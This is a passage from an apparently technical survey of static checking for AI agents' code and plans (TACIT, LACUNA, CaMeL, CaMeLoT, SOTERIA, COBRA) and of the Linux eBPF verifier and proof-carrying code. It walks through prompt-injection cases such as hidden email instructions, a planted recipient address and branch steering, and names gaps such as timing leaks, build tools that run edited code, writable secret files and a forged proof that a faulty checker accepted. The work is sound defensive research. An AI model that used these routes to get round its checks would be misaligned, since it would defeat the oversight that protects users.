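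Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's task completion rate as comparable to CaMeL's, but the results vary widely. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of the office tasks and CaMeL 81.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1.4%.

### LACUNA and code written in place

In LACUNA, which the same group presented in May 2026, a developer marks the place for the model's code by writing `agent[T]("task")`, where `T` is the required type. LACUNA inserts the generated code into a copy of the surrounding source and runs the same compiler again with the same settings. The names available at that point determine which resources the code may use. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a block holds an object called `io` for reading files. The generated code may use `io` to read a file and return its text, but if it returns a function that would read files later,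 the compiler rejects it because `io` would outlive its block.

The generated code can call `agent` again, and LACUNA checks each nested call the same way. To give a sub-agent less access, a developer can put its call in a separate function and pass in only what it needs. The sub-agent can then use those values and the program's global definitions, but not the caller's local variables.

Nested calls also make the `Classified` wrapper more flexible. In TACIT, the agent's model has to write the function for `map` without seeing the secret. In LACUNA, that function can call a trusted local model, which reads the contract and writes code for it. The compiler checks this new code inside `map`, where the code still cannot use the network or any other object capability.

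A rejected piece of code changes nothing, but a task with nested calls can still fail after making changes. For example, the outer code might write `summary.txt` and then call `agent` for the next step. If the model fails to produce valid code for that step, the call throws an exception, but `summary.txt` remains on disk. An accepted program can also stop partway for ordinary reasons, such as a lost connection.

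Zhao and colleagues measured LACUNA's 8.6% rejection rate by running DeepSeek-V4-Flash on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents. Two-thirds of the questions needed no retries, and the average was 0.7 per question. The agent answered 27.1% correctly. Zhao and colleagues conclude that checking did not reduce accuracy, but the test can't establish this because they didn't run the agent without the check.

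On AgentDojo, 8 of 1,898 attacks succeeded against LACUNA, 7 of them with Gemini 2.5 Pro. LACUNA completed more tasks than TACIT in seven of the eight combinations of model and task set, though usually by only a few points. Zhao and colleagues point out that the types cannot stop an attacker who gets the model to misuse access that the task needs, such as by sending the wrong message when the task requires sending messages. The developer also decides how much access to grant, and the compiler only enforces that decision.

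Capture checking is optional in LACUNA. Without it, the compiler still catches missing names and wrong types, but a function's type no longer shows which resources the function can use. Zhao and colleagues also recommend safe mode, because otherwise any code can use reflection or start another program without holding an object capability.

### Leaks and errors outside the types

Neither system prevents leaks through timing channels. A pure function's running time can reveal part of a password, even though the result stays wrapped. Odersky and colleagues explicitly exclude timing leaks from their guarantee, along with leaks through whether a program finishes.

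External commands are a larger gap in practice. When an agent's program starts another program, Scala's types don't restrict what the second program does, and the only static limit is the list of permitted commands. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox where security is critical. But one of their examples of a safe command is `sbt`, a build tool. Like `make`, it runs code from project files that the agent may have edited.

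The wrapper keeps secrets from leaking but does not protect the files that hold them. According to Glama's copy of the documentation, a program can wrap any text and write it to a classified file. It could replace the machine's list of accepted login keys with an attacker's key without reading any secrets. Administrators can turn off writing to classified files, but the default allows it.

Developers have to check the library code that the compiler accepts without verification. Odersky and colleagues give the example of a cache that stores a function's results in an untracked variable. The cache is safe only if the variable holds only those results and the function always returns the same result for the same input. A developer must confirm both before marking the cache `@assumeSafe`.

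TACIT's shared library is about 1,000 lines long, so one person can review all of it, but small details matter, such as which constructors are private. In the published interface, `IOCapability`, the object a program needs to request access, has a private constructor, but `Network` does not. Some other rule must stop a program from creating its own network object inside a function that the compiler considers pure. A reviewer should try to compile such a program to check that the compiler rejects it.

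## Checking arguments, data flow and the order of calls

A program that overwrote the invoices instead of writing to `out/` would have the same bound, {read, write}, as the corrected invoice program. Capability types can name the folder, but most agents write Python, which doesn't have them. A checker for Python has to work out each call's arguments from the program's text. For some policies, it also has to work out where the data came from and the order of the calls.

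### Proving how a path begins

`save` writes to a constant path, `"out/summary.txt"`, which the checker can compare directly with the grant. `load` is harder because it passes a variable to `read_file`. The checker can accept this if the capability map also states that every path from `list_dir` begins with the folder's name. But suppose the model took the file names from an index instead:

```python
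def load():
    names = read_file("invoices/index.txt").splitlines()
    return [float(read_file("invoices/" + n)) for n in names]
```

The checker can't know what the index will contain, but it can still describe the path. Søndergaard, in *String Abstract Domains and Their Combination*, surveys ways to describe sets of strings for abstract interpretation. One of them is a pair ⟨*p*, *s*⟩, which stands for every string that starts with *p* and ends with *s*. With ε for the empty string, the rules are:

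- A constant *t* becomes ⟨*t*, *t*⟩, and a completely unknown string becomes ⟨ε, ε⟩.
- Putting one string after another keeps the start of the first and the end of the second, so ⟨*p*, *s*⟩ followed by ⟨*p*′, *s*′⟩ gives ⟨*p*, *s*′⟩.
- If two branches produce different strings, the result keeps their longest common start and longest common end.

The path in `load` is therefore ⟨`invoices/`, ε⟩. Whatever the index contains, every path that `load` passes to `read_file` begins with `invoices/`.

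The rule for branches can cause false alarms. Suppose the grant covers both `invoices/` and `inbox/`, and the program picks one of them at run time. Their longest common prefix is `in`, which also matches `internal/`, so the checker rejects the program. The checker would avoid this alarm if it kept a small set of complete strings, another method in Søndergaard's survey.

String analysis often depends on numbers. If a program keeps only the first `k` characters of a path, the result may be `invoices/` or `inv`, depending on `k`. Researchers used to define each string analysis together with a specific number analysis, which made both hard to reuse. *Whole-value analysis by abstract interpretation* (2026) presents a framework in which the analyses exchange simple facts, such as equalities and inequalities, so researchers can replace either one without having to prove again that the other is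 sound.

### Why the file may lie elsewhere

The analysis proves something about the text of a path, which doesn't guarantee that the program opens only the files it was granted. If the index contains the line `../secrets/keys.txt`, the program opens `invoices/../secrets/keys.txt`. That path begins with `invoices/`, but `..` means the parent folder, so the file is in `secrets/`. Links cause the same problem, because `invoices/march.txt` may be a link to a file in another folder.

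A more detailed description of strings could express "begins with `invoices/` and has no parent-folder segment". Regular languages, the sets of strings that simple pattern-matching machines can recognise, can express this, though Søndergaard warns that the machines can grow very large. The extra detail would help only if the program filtered the names itself, since an unfiltered name could contain anything. No string analysis can rule out links, because they exist on the disk and someone could add one after the check.

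Something therefore has to check the file when the program opens it. The Go Blog warns that if a program first follows all the links and confirms that the resulting path is inside the folder, another program can replace the file with a link before it is opened.

It is safer to check and open the file in a single operation, using a handle for the folder. According to Go's design proposal, `openat`, the usual Unix call for opening a file relative to a folder, still accepts absolute paths, parent-folder segments and links that lead outside. Linux has a stricter version, `openat2`, with an option to reject them. Go 1.24 added a similar handle called `os.Root`, but its protection depends on the platform. According to a comment in Go's source code, `os.Root` has the same gap between check and use on the JavaScript platform, so it cannot guarantee that operations stay inside the folder.

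With a handle named `invoices`, the program could look like this:

```python
def load():
    names = invoices.read("index.txt").splitlines()
    return [float(invoices.read(n)) for n in names]
```

The static check now only has to show that the program reads files through `invoices` and in no other way. The handle keeps each read inside the folder, but a bad name in the index stops the program partway through. Checking paths in advance is still useful, because the static check can reject a constant path outside the grant before anything runs.

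### Labels that follow the data

Suppose the user allows the metrics call after all, provided that it reveals nothing about the invoices. The grant now covers both the server's address and the capability, so the checker has to determine whether the data in the call depends on an invoice.

Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, showed how a compiler can do this. Each variable and file gets a label, and the policy specifies which labels may flow to which others. The labels form a lattice, as the sets of capabilities did. The invoice program needs only two labels, public and private, with public below private, so data may flow from public to private but not back. A value computed from several others gets the join of their labels, so a sum of one private number and ten public ones is private.

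An explicit flow occurs when a program copies a value or computes a new one from it. In the original program, `value` comes from the invoices and is private, which makes `text` and `len(text)` private too. The metrics server may receive only public data, so the compiler rejects the call.

A program can also reveal a value without copying any of it:

```python
if value > 1000:
    post("metrics.example", "large")
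else:
    post("metrics.example", "small")
```

Both messages are public constants, but which one the server receives reveals whether the total is above 1,000. This is an implicit flow. Denning and Denning's rule requires that the label of a condition be allowed to flow to everything the branches change. Here the condition is private and the server is public, so the compiler rejects the program.

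The rule has to cover branches that don't run. In Denning and Denning's example, `x` is 0 or 1. The program sets `y` to 1, then changes it to 0 if `x` is 0, so `y` always equals `x` at the end. When `x` is 1, the second assignment never happens, so a system that labelled only the assignments that ran would leave `y` public.

Where a program stores a value can also reveal information. If an array contains only zeros and the program sets element `i` to 1, anyone who can read the array can find `i`. Similarly, if an agent names an empty file after a client, the file still reveals the client's name.

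No algorithm can identify exactly the programs that leak, by the same halting argument as before. Denning and Denning therefore reject any program whose text specifies a forbidden flow, even if the code that specifies it can never run. They proved that every program their compiler certifies is secure. *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* later turned the method into typing rules with their own soundness proof, so a compiler could infer the labels as it infers types.

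Errors can also leak private data. In another of Denning and Denning's examples, a program keeps adding a private number to a running sum and writes the count of additions to a public file. Eventually the sum becomes too large for the machine and the program stops. Someone who reads the last count can estimate the private number by dividing the largest possible sum by that count. Denning and Denning solved this by disabling such interruptions unless the program specifies how to handle them, which gives the compiler a flow to check. They excluded leaks through running time and power use from their analysis.

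They also left one check to run time. A compiler can't always tell whether `a[i]` is inside the array, so it adds code that checks the index. The handle for `invoices/` likewise splits the checking between static analysis and run time.

### CaMeL's labels at run time

Labels can also record how much to trust a value. If "trusted" ranks below "untrusted", the same rules stop untrusted text from determining, for example, who receives a payment. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, uses such labels against prompt injection and applies them while the program runs.

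As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, CaMeL uses two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan in restricted Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as an email address, but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. (CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, which is a third meaning of the word.)

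Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. For example, the policy for password changes denies the call unless the new password came from a trusted source. Instructions hidden in an email can alter a value that the quarantined model extracts, but they can't add a step to the plan.

CaMeL may detect a problem late. Nikolaou and colleagues describe an agent that investigates security alerts and needs approval to cut a computer off from the network. If the plan omits the approval step, CaMeL denies the call only when the agent reaches it, perhaps after a long and expensive investigation.

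### The case for verifying the whole plan

In *Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer argues that agents should "generate, verify, then execute". The model writes a complete workflow in a restricted format, and a verifier checks it against explicit rules before any of it runs. Meijer compares this to Java, which checks compiled code before running it. Checking a workflow can be simple and automatic even if writing a safe one is hard, and nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

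Meijer's main example is a request to fetch and summarise emails. One email contains an instruction to send the summary to an outside address. An agent that decides each step after reading the previous result may follow it. If the workflow was written before the emails were fetched, the instruction cannot add a step to it.

An attacker might still influence the workflow, for instance through a tool description that the model reads before it starts writing. Meijer therefore adds a data-flow rule that nothing from `fetch_email` may reach the body of `send_email` if the recipient is outside the company. An analyser can look for such a path and reject the workflow if it finds one. A runtime monitor could also block the `send_email` call, but by then the agent would already have fetched and processed private emails.

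*Return of the Theorem* (Meijer, 2026) proposes automated solvers that check agents' plans against formalised business rules. Meijer says that a verified workflow makes violations impossible, but this holds only for the rules that someone has written and the facts that the verifier can know in advance. He accepts that some checks must remain at run time. The article reports no tests of the proposal.

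### CaMeLoT on a three-line plan

Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, adds a check of this kind to CaMeL. Their example is a plan for sending Bob a message:

```python
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email = query_ai_assistant(f"Extract Bob's email from: {messages}", EmailAddress)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

The second line calls the quarantined model. Anyone who can post in the channel could plant a false address for Bob, so this plan might send the message to an attacker. CaMeLoT finds the problem in five steps:

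1. **Parse the plan.** CaMeLoT builds the syntax tree and extracts the three calls, their arguments and the variables they set.
2. **Label each value's origin.** There are four labels, in the order trusted < user < untrusted < quarantined model. A value computed from others takes the highest of their labels. `messages` comes from an outside tool and is untrusted, `email` gets the quarantined model's label, and the constant `"Meeting at 3pm"` is trusted.
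3. **Build a state machine.** It has a start state, one state for each call and an end state. The state for the third call records that the plan is sending a message and that the recipient is tainted, meaning that it has one of the two highest labels.
4. **Check the formula.** The policy is AG(`call_send_direct_message` ⇒ `recipient_trusted`). AG means "in every state on every path", so no path may send a message to a recipient that isn't trusted. A model checker, which is a program that examines all the states a machine can reach, finds that the third call breaks the rule.
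5. **Return the counterexample.** The model checker outputs the sequence of states that leads to the violation. CaMeLoT turns it into plain English and asks the privileged model to repair the plan, then checks the new version.

No tool has run at this point. A good repair would get Bob's address from the user or a trusted directory. But constants are labelled trusted, so the plan would also pass if the model invented an address and wrote it in. Trusting constants is reasonable when they are copied from the user's request, and a stricter checker could confirm that each sensitive constant appears there.

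The state machine includes both outcomes of a branch, whatever the condition, and allows a loop to repeat any number of times. Some safe plans will therefore fail the check, as also happens with the capability bound.

The formulas can also express rules about order, like those in ETAS, and about what must eventually happen. For example, a plan that opens an incident ticket must later resolve it or pass it to the response team. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven such rules for a security team and, for each rule, altered a safe plan to break it. CaMeLoT rejected all seven altered plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught only the one that passed a tainted value to a tool. This result was expected, because the researchers had designed most of the rules to be ones CaMeL could not check. Checking that something eventually happens also relies on the assumption that tools work. The machine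 for the message plan has no transition for a failed call, but a real plan could stop when a call fails and leave its ticket open.

### What static checking covered

Nikolaou and colleagues could fully restate 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo's tools as formulas. The other six depend on facts that don't exist until the plan runs, such as who can read a shared file at that moment. Some labels can't be determined from the plan either. For example, the description of a calendar event is trusted if the user wrote it and untrusted if someone else did. CaMeLoT treats such values as tainted and leaves CaMeL to handle rules about who may read what.

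They also ran both systems on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to write the plans. "Fail" means the system allowed a plan that didn't do what the user wanted.

| Outcome | Slack | Banking | Travel | Workspace | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 6 | 5 | 9 | 22 | 42 |
| Only CaMeLoT passes | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Only CaMeL passes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Both block | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 17 |
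| Both fail | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 22 |

Excluding the 22 failures, the two systems agreed on 59 of 75 plans. Most of the disagreements came from facts known only at run time. Both systems blocked 17 plans, but CaMeLoT did so without first running them up to the forbidden call.

These runs contained no attacks, so every blocked plan was an attempt at a legitimate task. The table therefore shows how often the policies block legitimate tasks, but not how well either system stops attacks. The researchers had switched off repairs, except where a plan used a Python feature that CaMeLoT doesn't support. With repairs, some of the blocked tasks might have succeeded.

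CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request. The model fills in fixed templates, such as "A must happen before B", and ordinary code turns them into formulas. This avoided the malformed rules that models often produced when they wrote formulas directly. GPT-4.1 nano did worst at this, with only 182 of 655 formulas valid. Well-formed rules can still be wrong. The templates captured exactly the right set of required changes for 85 of the 97 tasks.

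### Contracts and the cancellation plan

CaMeLoT's formulas describe which tools a plan calls and whether their arguments are tainted, but not the arguments' values. One of its rules is meant to make a plan confirm a computer before isolating it, but a plan that confirmed one computer and isolated another would satisfy that rule.

Checking rules about values requires a description of what each tool needs and does. A precondition is a condition that must be true before a call, such as that the payment amount is positive. A postcondition is one that will be true afterwards. Together, they form the tool's contract.

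Postconditions are easy to make too weak. In an example from Meijer, a user asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the model writes a workflow that deletes `*.txt`, which matches every text file in the folder. This workflow satisfies a postcondition that requires only that the two files be gone. To rule it out, the postcondition must also require that all other files remain, which is called a frame condition.

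He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, use contracts to verify plans for customer service and other tasks. In one example, a customer wants to cancel a flight reservation, and the model writes a plan like this:

```python
resv = get_reservation(id)
hours = hours_since(resv.booked)
if hours <= 24:
    cancel(id)
else:
    refuse()
```

The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, but only if the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip. He and colleagues write the second condition as a formula. For every cancellation *c*, there must be a flown-status check *d* such that:

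*d* comes before *c*, reservation(*d*) = reservation(*c*), and result(*d*) = "not flown"

SOTERIA translates the plan and the formula for Dafny, a programming language with an automated verifier. The translation adds a log for each relevant tool, recording the order, arguments and result of each call. These logs exist only during verification. Dafny must prove, at every point where the plan can end, that each cancellation in the logs has a matching earlier check. On the path where `hours` is at most 24, the logs contain a cancellation and no checks, so the proof fails. SOTERIA rejects the plan and tells the model which rule the plan broke.

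Dafny also checks that each call meets its precondition and that the plan can't get stuck, for example because neither branch applies. The proof assumes the contracts describe the tools correctly, and it requires the plan to have no cycles.

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA on 207 tasks with four models. They measured conformance, the share of tasks with no broken rules. SOTERIA reached 100% with every model on all three benchmarks. An agent without protection and three existing guardrail systems reached 93% at most. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

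| Benchmark | Tasks | Completed, no protection | Completed without violations, no protection | Completed without violations, SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 114 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 43 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

SOTERIA's 100% conformance is due more to its runtime monitor than to static checking. In SOTERIA's normal mode, a model carries out the plan and may depart from it, so the monitor checks every call against the same rules that define conformance. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, conformance was 74% with unverified plans, 80% with verified plans, and 100% with the monitor added. With Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 54%, 56% and 100%. SOTERIA also runs plans that it couldn't fully verify, relying on the monitor to catch violations. Without a monitor, a static checker would have to reject those plans.

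Conformance also depends on having the right rules. He et al. spent a few hours per benchmark turning the policies into formulas, and corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results.

The gains in completed tasks are more impressive, because a system can easily avoid violations by doing very little. Without protection, Opus often gathered all the necessary information about a retail order and then passed the customer to a human. A plan specified which change to make. The gain was smaller in a repeated test on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer planning attempts. SOTERIA averaged 50.8% in that test, and the best guardrail system averaged 48.0%. On Toolathlon, which involves long tasks with files and documents, both Claude models completed fewer tasks with SOTERIA than without protection when tasks completed with violations are also counted.

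### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

SOTERIA writes a new plan at each turn of a conversation, because the customer's reply may change what the agent should do. Other requests have the same difficulty without any conversation. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) sorts tasks into three classes, which apply to the invoices as follows:

| Class | Example | Can the model write the whole plan first? |
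|---|---|---|
| Safe | Add up the amounts | Yes, as ordinary code |
| Safe with Influence | Summarise the notes on the invoices | Yes, with a model that processes the text but can't call tools. Planted text may distort the summary. |
| Replan-Needed | Do whatever the notes ask | No, because the steps are unknown until the agent reads the notes |

Replan-Needed tasks conflict with the defence's aim because the user is asking the agent to take instructions from data. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* reports that its method can't support these tasks but can support many other web tasks.

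Even a predictable task can go wrong if its environment changes. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent with a fixed plan may keep repeating a failing call when it should read the new documentation and switch to another address.

One response is to commit to a plan with many branches before starting, as COBRA does in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026). COBRA completed fewer of 361 computer tasks than an agent that used the same model but decided each step as it went, because it is hard to predict what a screen will show. An attacker can also influence which branch the agent takes. If a plan pays one supplier when a web page shows "approved" and another when it doesn't, whoever controls the page chooses the supplier, even though both names are trusted constants. This is an implicit flow, and labels that only follow values will miss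 it. COBRA therefore also enforces limits on the data for whichever branch the agent takes.

The alternative is to replan and check again. *Kaer* (2026) describes a system that starts with a minimal plan and revises it only when a step fails. The system limits how information about the failure can affect the new plan, for example by reducing a message to one of a few fixed values. It accepts the revised plan only if the plan meets every policy or the user explicitly authorises an exception.

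A checker for later plans must account for what has already happened. If the first plan obtained approval, the second may be allowed to act on it. If the first opened a ticket, the second has to close it. A checker that looked at each plan separately would get both cases wrong.

Labels become less useful after the model has read untrusted data. CaMeLoT can treat the constants in a plan as trusted because the privileged model read only trusted text before writing it. If that model has since read the notes on the invoices, an account number in its next plan may have come from an attacker. Denning and Denning's rules would then label everything in the new plan untrusted, which would block most useful actions. To resolve this, the planner in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) can ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each call. The planner also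 has access to the labels and policies, and it chooses when to expose untrusted data to the model.

Replanning doesn't weaken a capability bound in this way, because the bound depends only on the program's text and the capability map. If the grant excludes network access, the checker will reject a second plan that calls `post`, whatever the model read before writing it.

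## Testing the checker and deciding how far to trust it

Linux has checked programs before running them, on a very large scale, for more than a decade. Its eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter) system lets users load small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic or monitor other software. A faulty program there could crash the machine or give an attacker full control of it, so a static analyser called the verifier examines each program as it loads, and the kernel runs only those that pass.

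### How the Linux verifier works

Gershuni, Amit and colleagues (2019), in *Simple and Precise Static Analysis of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions*, give an example of a common kind of eBPF program, slightly simplified here. It sets the first eight bytes of a network packet to zero:

```c
long *start = packet_start;
long *end = packet_end;
if (start + 1 > end) return;
*start = 0;
```

A `long` is eight bytes, so `start + 1` is the address eight bytes after the start. The third line stops the program if the packet is shorter than eight bytes.

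The verifier first rejects programs that jump outside their own code or contain unreachable code, according to the eBPF Foundation. It then goes through every path one instruction at a time. For each register, a slot where the processor holds a value, it records whether the value is a plain number or a pointer, and what the pointer refers to. At the `if`, it follows both paths. One returns immediately. On the other, the packet must have at least eight bytes, so the write is safe. Without the `if`, the verifier would reject the program.

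The verifier also tracks which numbers a register may hold. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) explains that it keeps four ranges for each register, signed and unsigned for both 64-bit and 32-bit values, and records which bits it knows. The pattern `01x0`, where `x` is an unknown bit, stands for 4 or 6. Branches narrow the ranges. If a number is between 5 and 15 and the program takes a branch that requires more than 10, the range becomes 11 to 15.

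An eBPF program can't call arbitrary kernel functions. The kernel offers a set of helper functions, and the program's type determines which of them it may call, so a program that filters packets gets a different set from one that traces system activity. The verifier also checks the arguments of each call.

Following every path can take a long time. *State Pruning* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2025) shows how one conditional jump makes a six-instruction program require nine instructions of analysis, because the ending shared by both paths is analysed twice. The verifier therefore saves its analysis state at certain instructions. If it reaches one of them again and a saved state covers the new one, it skips the rest of that path. It stops analysing a program after one million instructions. Gershuni and colleagues found that developers of Cilium, a networking tool for containers, had limited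 a loop to four packet headers to stay within the verifier's complexity limits, although real packets can have more.

### Safe programs that Linux rejects

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program stores two records, one after the other, in an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up *u* bytes, where *u* is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte *u*, and the program limits it to 800 − *u* bytes, so it can't go past byte *u* + (800 − *u*) = 800, the end of the buffer.

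But the verifier keeps a separate range for each number. The second record's start and length each have a range of 0 to 800, and the verifier doesn't track that a later start means a shorter record. When it adds the two ranges, it gets an end as high as 1,600, so it rejects the program.

In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) reproduced 235 rejections from forum questions, bug reports, code fixes and the kernel's own tests. In 44 of them (19%), the source code was correct. The fix was needed in the compiler in 18 of these cases, the environment in 14 and the verifier itself in 12. They collected only rejections, so these figures don't show how often the verifier rejects safe programs.

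Some of these false alarms arise because the verifier reads compiled code. A compiler can turn a pointer into something that looks like a plain number, and the verifier then rejects the program for using it as an address. *Rex* (2025) describes this as a gap between what the programming language guarantees developers and what the verifier requires.

The verifier's error messages make repairs harder because they show where the analysis stopped, not where it lost the information it needed. Zheng and colleagues built a tool that finds this earlier point. The model Qwen3.6 27B repaired 22 of 75 rejected programs on its first try when given the verifier's own log, and 38 when given the tool's diagnosis. For the same reason, a checker for agents should show the line where its analysis lost information.

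False alarms can also do serious damage. Suppose the verifier's range for a number is 0 to 15, but its record of known bits shows that the number is exactly 15. No run can take a branch that requires the number to be at most 10. At such a branch, an older version of the verifier used only the range and narrowed it to 0 to 10. It then used the known bits to raise the minimum to 15, which put the minimum above the maximum. The verifier then discarded its information about the number and analysed the impossible path anyway, where it might find an "unsafe" operation and reject the program.

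Vishwanathan and colleagues trace more than three years of bug reports to contradictions like this. In one incident, Linux rejected valid Cilium programs after a server restarted, and an entire cluster lost its network connections. Their fix checks whether any number satisfies all five descriptions and, if not, drops the path. It adds 1.48% to the verifier's work on average, and mainline Linux already includes its central operation.

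### Unsafe programs that Linux accepted

The verifier has also accepted unsafe programs many times. *SafeBPF* (2024) counted 41 recorded vulnerabilities, 28 of which concerned memory safety, and cites a finding that vulnerabilities stay in the kernel for an average of 1,800 days. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) says the verifier is hard to keep correct because it is large, complex and frequently changed. For example, the verifier may wrongly treat a path as covered by an earlier one and skip it.

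Even a perfect verifier would not have prevented most of eBPF's flaws. In *eBPF Security in the Wild*, Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026) combined kernel fixes, automated bug reports and public vulnerability records, and found flaws in three parts of the trusted base. Most were in the runtime, which carries out the programs' operations. Fewer were in the verifier and in the compiler that translates accepted programs into machine code.

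Researchers have proved parts of the verifier correct. *Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* (2024) describes Agni, a tool that turns the verifier's C code for tracking numbers into logical formulas and checks whether the code is sound. According to Vishwanathan and colleagues, Agni has verified the rules for arithmetic and jumps in versions up to Linux 7.1-rc1. These proofs don't cover the decision to skip a path. They also didn't reveal the contradictory ranges, because they covered only descriptions that at least one number satisfies.

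Linux distributions have responded to this record with caution. *SafeBPF* notes that most of them by default prevent ordinary users from loading eBPF programs. They use the verifier to catch mistakes by administrators and trusted software, but they don't rely on it alone to stop an attacker. An agent exposed to prompt injection is more like an attacker than like trusted software.

### PREVAIL

Gershuni and colleagues built an alternative verifier, PREVAIL, using abstract interpretation. Where two paths meet, PREVAIL joins their descriptions into one, so the number of paths matters much less. Joining loses information, and PREVAIL compensates by tracking differences between pairs of values, in the form *X* − *Y* ≤ *C*. This lets it record facts such as "the packet ends at least eight bytes after this pointer", which a separate range for each value can't express.

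PREVAIL proved 191 of 192 real programs safe, while an analysis that tracked each variable's range separately failed on 64. Gershuni and colleagues also found nine safe programs that developers had to change because the Linux verifier rejected them, and PREVAIL proved all nine safe. On a test program that compared two pairs of strings, the Linux verifier reached its limit at 69 loop iterations, but PREVAIL's running time grew only in proportion to the number of iterations.

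PREVAIL took up to 5.2 seconds per program and was slower than the Linux verifier on the main test set. Those programs had already passed the Linux verifier, as Gershuni and colleagues point out, so the results provide little evidence of how often PREVAIL would accept an unsafe program. The added precision of tracking differences would not be enough to prove that the program with the 800-byte buffer is safe, because its safety depends on a sum.

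Microsoft chose PREVAIL for its Windows version of eBPF (Microsoft, *Progress on making eBPF work on Windows*, 2021). *PREVAIL understanding the Windows eBPF verifier* (2023) notes that the software has changed considerably since 2019, though its design has not.

Gershuni and colleagues proved that their method is sound, but the proof did not prevent mistakes in the software. In September 2026, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-53671* (2026) and Enginsight's *CVE-2026-53706* (2026) listed two flaws that made PREVAIL report unsafe programs as safe. In both cases, the analyser did not account for part of what an instruction does. Version 0.2.4 fixed both flaws.

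*Mitigating Bugs in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Gerhorst and Hönig, 2025) proposes checking each program with two different verifiers, so that one may catch what the other misses. This helps only when the two have different flaws. It also increases false alarms, because a program must pass both.

### Programs that carry their own proofs

PREVAIL used too much memory to run inside the kernel. Gershuni and colleagues suggested leaving the hard part of the analysis to the untrusted user and having the kernel check the result. This follows an older idea called proof-carrying code. As Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), explains, whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it is safe, and the machine that will run it only has to check the proof. It works in four steps:

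1. The consumer, who will run the program, publishes a safety policy that states what must be true before each operation.
2. The producer uses the policy and the code to compute a formula. If the formula can be proved, the program obeys the policy.
3. The producer finds a proof and sends it with the code.
4. The consumer computes the formula again from the code it received, then checks that each step of the proof follows from the rules.

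For the packet program, the formula would be "if the packet has at least eight bytes, then the first eight bytes are inside it." If an attacker removes the `if` line, the formula loses its condition and becomes false for short packets, so the old proof no longer works. An attacker can change the code and the proof together, but if the new proof is valid, the new code is safe too.

Checking was fast even in the 1990s. Necula and Lee wrote packet filters whose proofs took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check (*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, 1996). Finding the proofs was the main difficulty. Necula doubted that verifying finished programs this way would scale to realistic sizes, and thought having compilers produce the proofs was more promising.

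The method removes the most complicated components from the trusted base, but not all of it:

| Component | Must the consumer trust it? |
|---|---|
| The program's author, whether a person or a model | No |
| The analyser or solver that found the proof | No |
| The compiler, if the proof is about the compiled code | No |
| The safety policy | Yes |
| The software that computes the formula | Yes |
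| The proof rules and the proof checker | Yes |
| The runtime and the hardware | Yes |

Sun (2025) proposed adding such proofs to Linux in a set of patches titled *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*. When the verifier is about to reject a program, it writes a formula that is true when the program reaches this point and the safety check fails. It sends the formula to a solver outside the kernel. If the solver proves that the formula is never true, the kernel checks the proof and continues its analysis.

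For the program with the buffer, the formula states that *u* is between 0 and 800 and that *u* + (800 − *u*) is greater than 800. The important step in the proof simplifies the sum to 800, which is not greater than 800. With this method, Linux accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected. Solvers can have more than 500,000 lines of code, but the kernel has to trust only a proof checker of about 5,000 lines.

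Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the proof checker's 5,000 lines. For some proof steps, the checker accepted the stated conclusion without checking it. Other bugs let it read or write outside its own memory. One rule ignored that numbers wrap around when they get too large for the space available. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, for example, 64 × 2 gives −128 instead of 128. The rule could therefore prove something false, and from one false statement a proof can reach any conclusion. Cai and colleagues used this rule to write a 13-step proof that the checker accepted for every formula, including ones that were plainly true. An attacker could have attached such a proof to an unsafe program.

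Their replacement, Keel, comes with machine-checked proofs that it accepts only valid proofs, handles memory correctly and finishes within a set limit. It is also 1.3 times as fast overall. Users still have to trust the C compiler, the program that prints Keel's C code, the part of the verifier that writes the formula, and the formal descriptions of arithmetic, C and the kernel's functions.

Keel and the faulty checker gave the same verdict on all 1,588 real program files. More tests on those files would not have revealed the 13 bugs, because only unusual or deliberately malicious proofs triggered them.

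### Whether models can write the proofs

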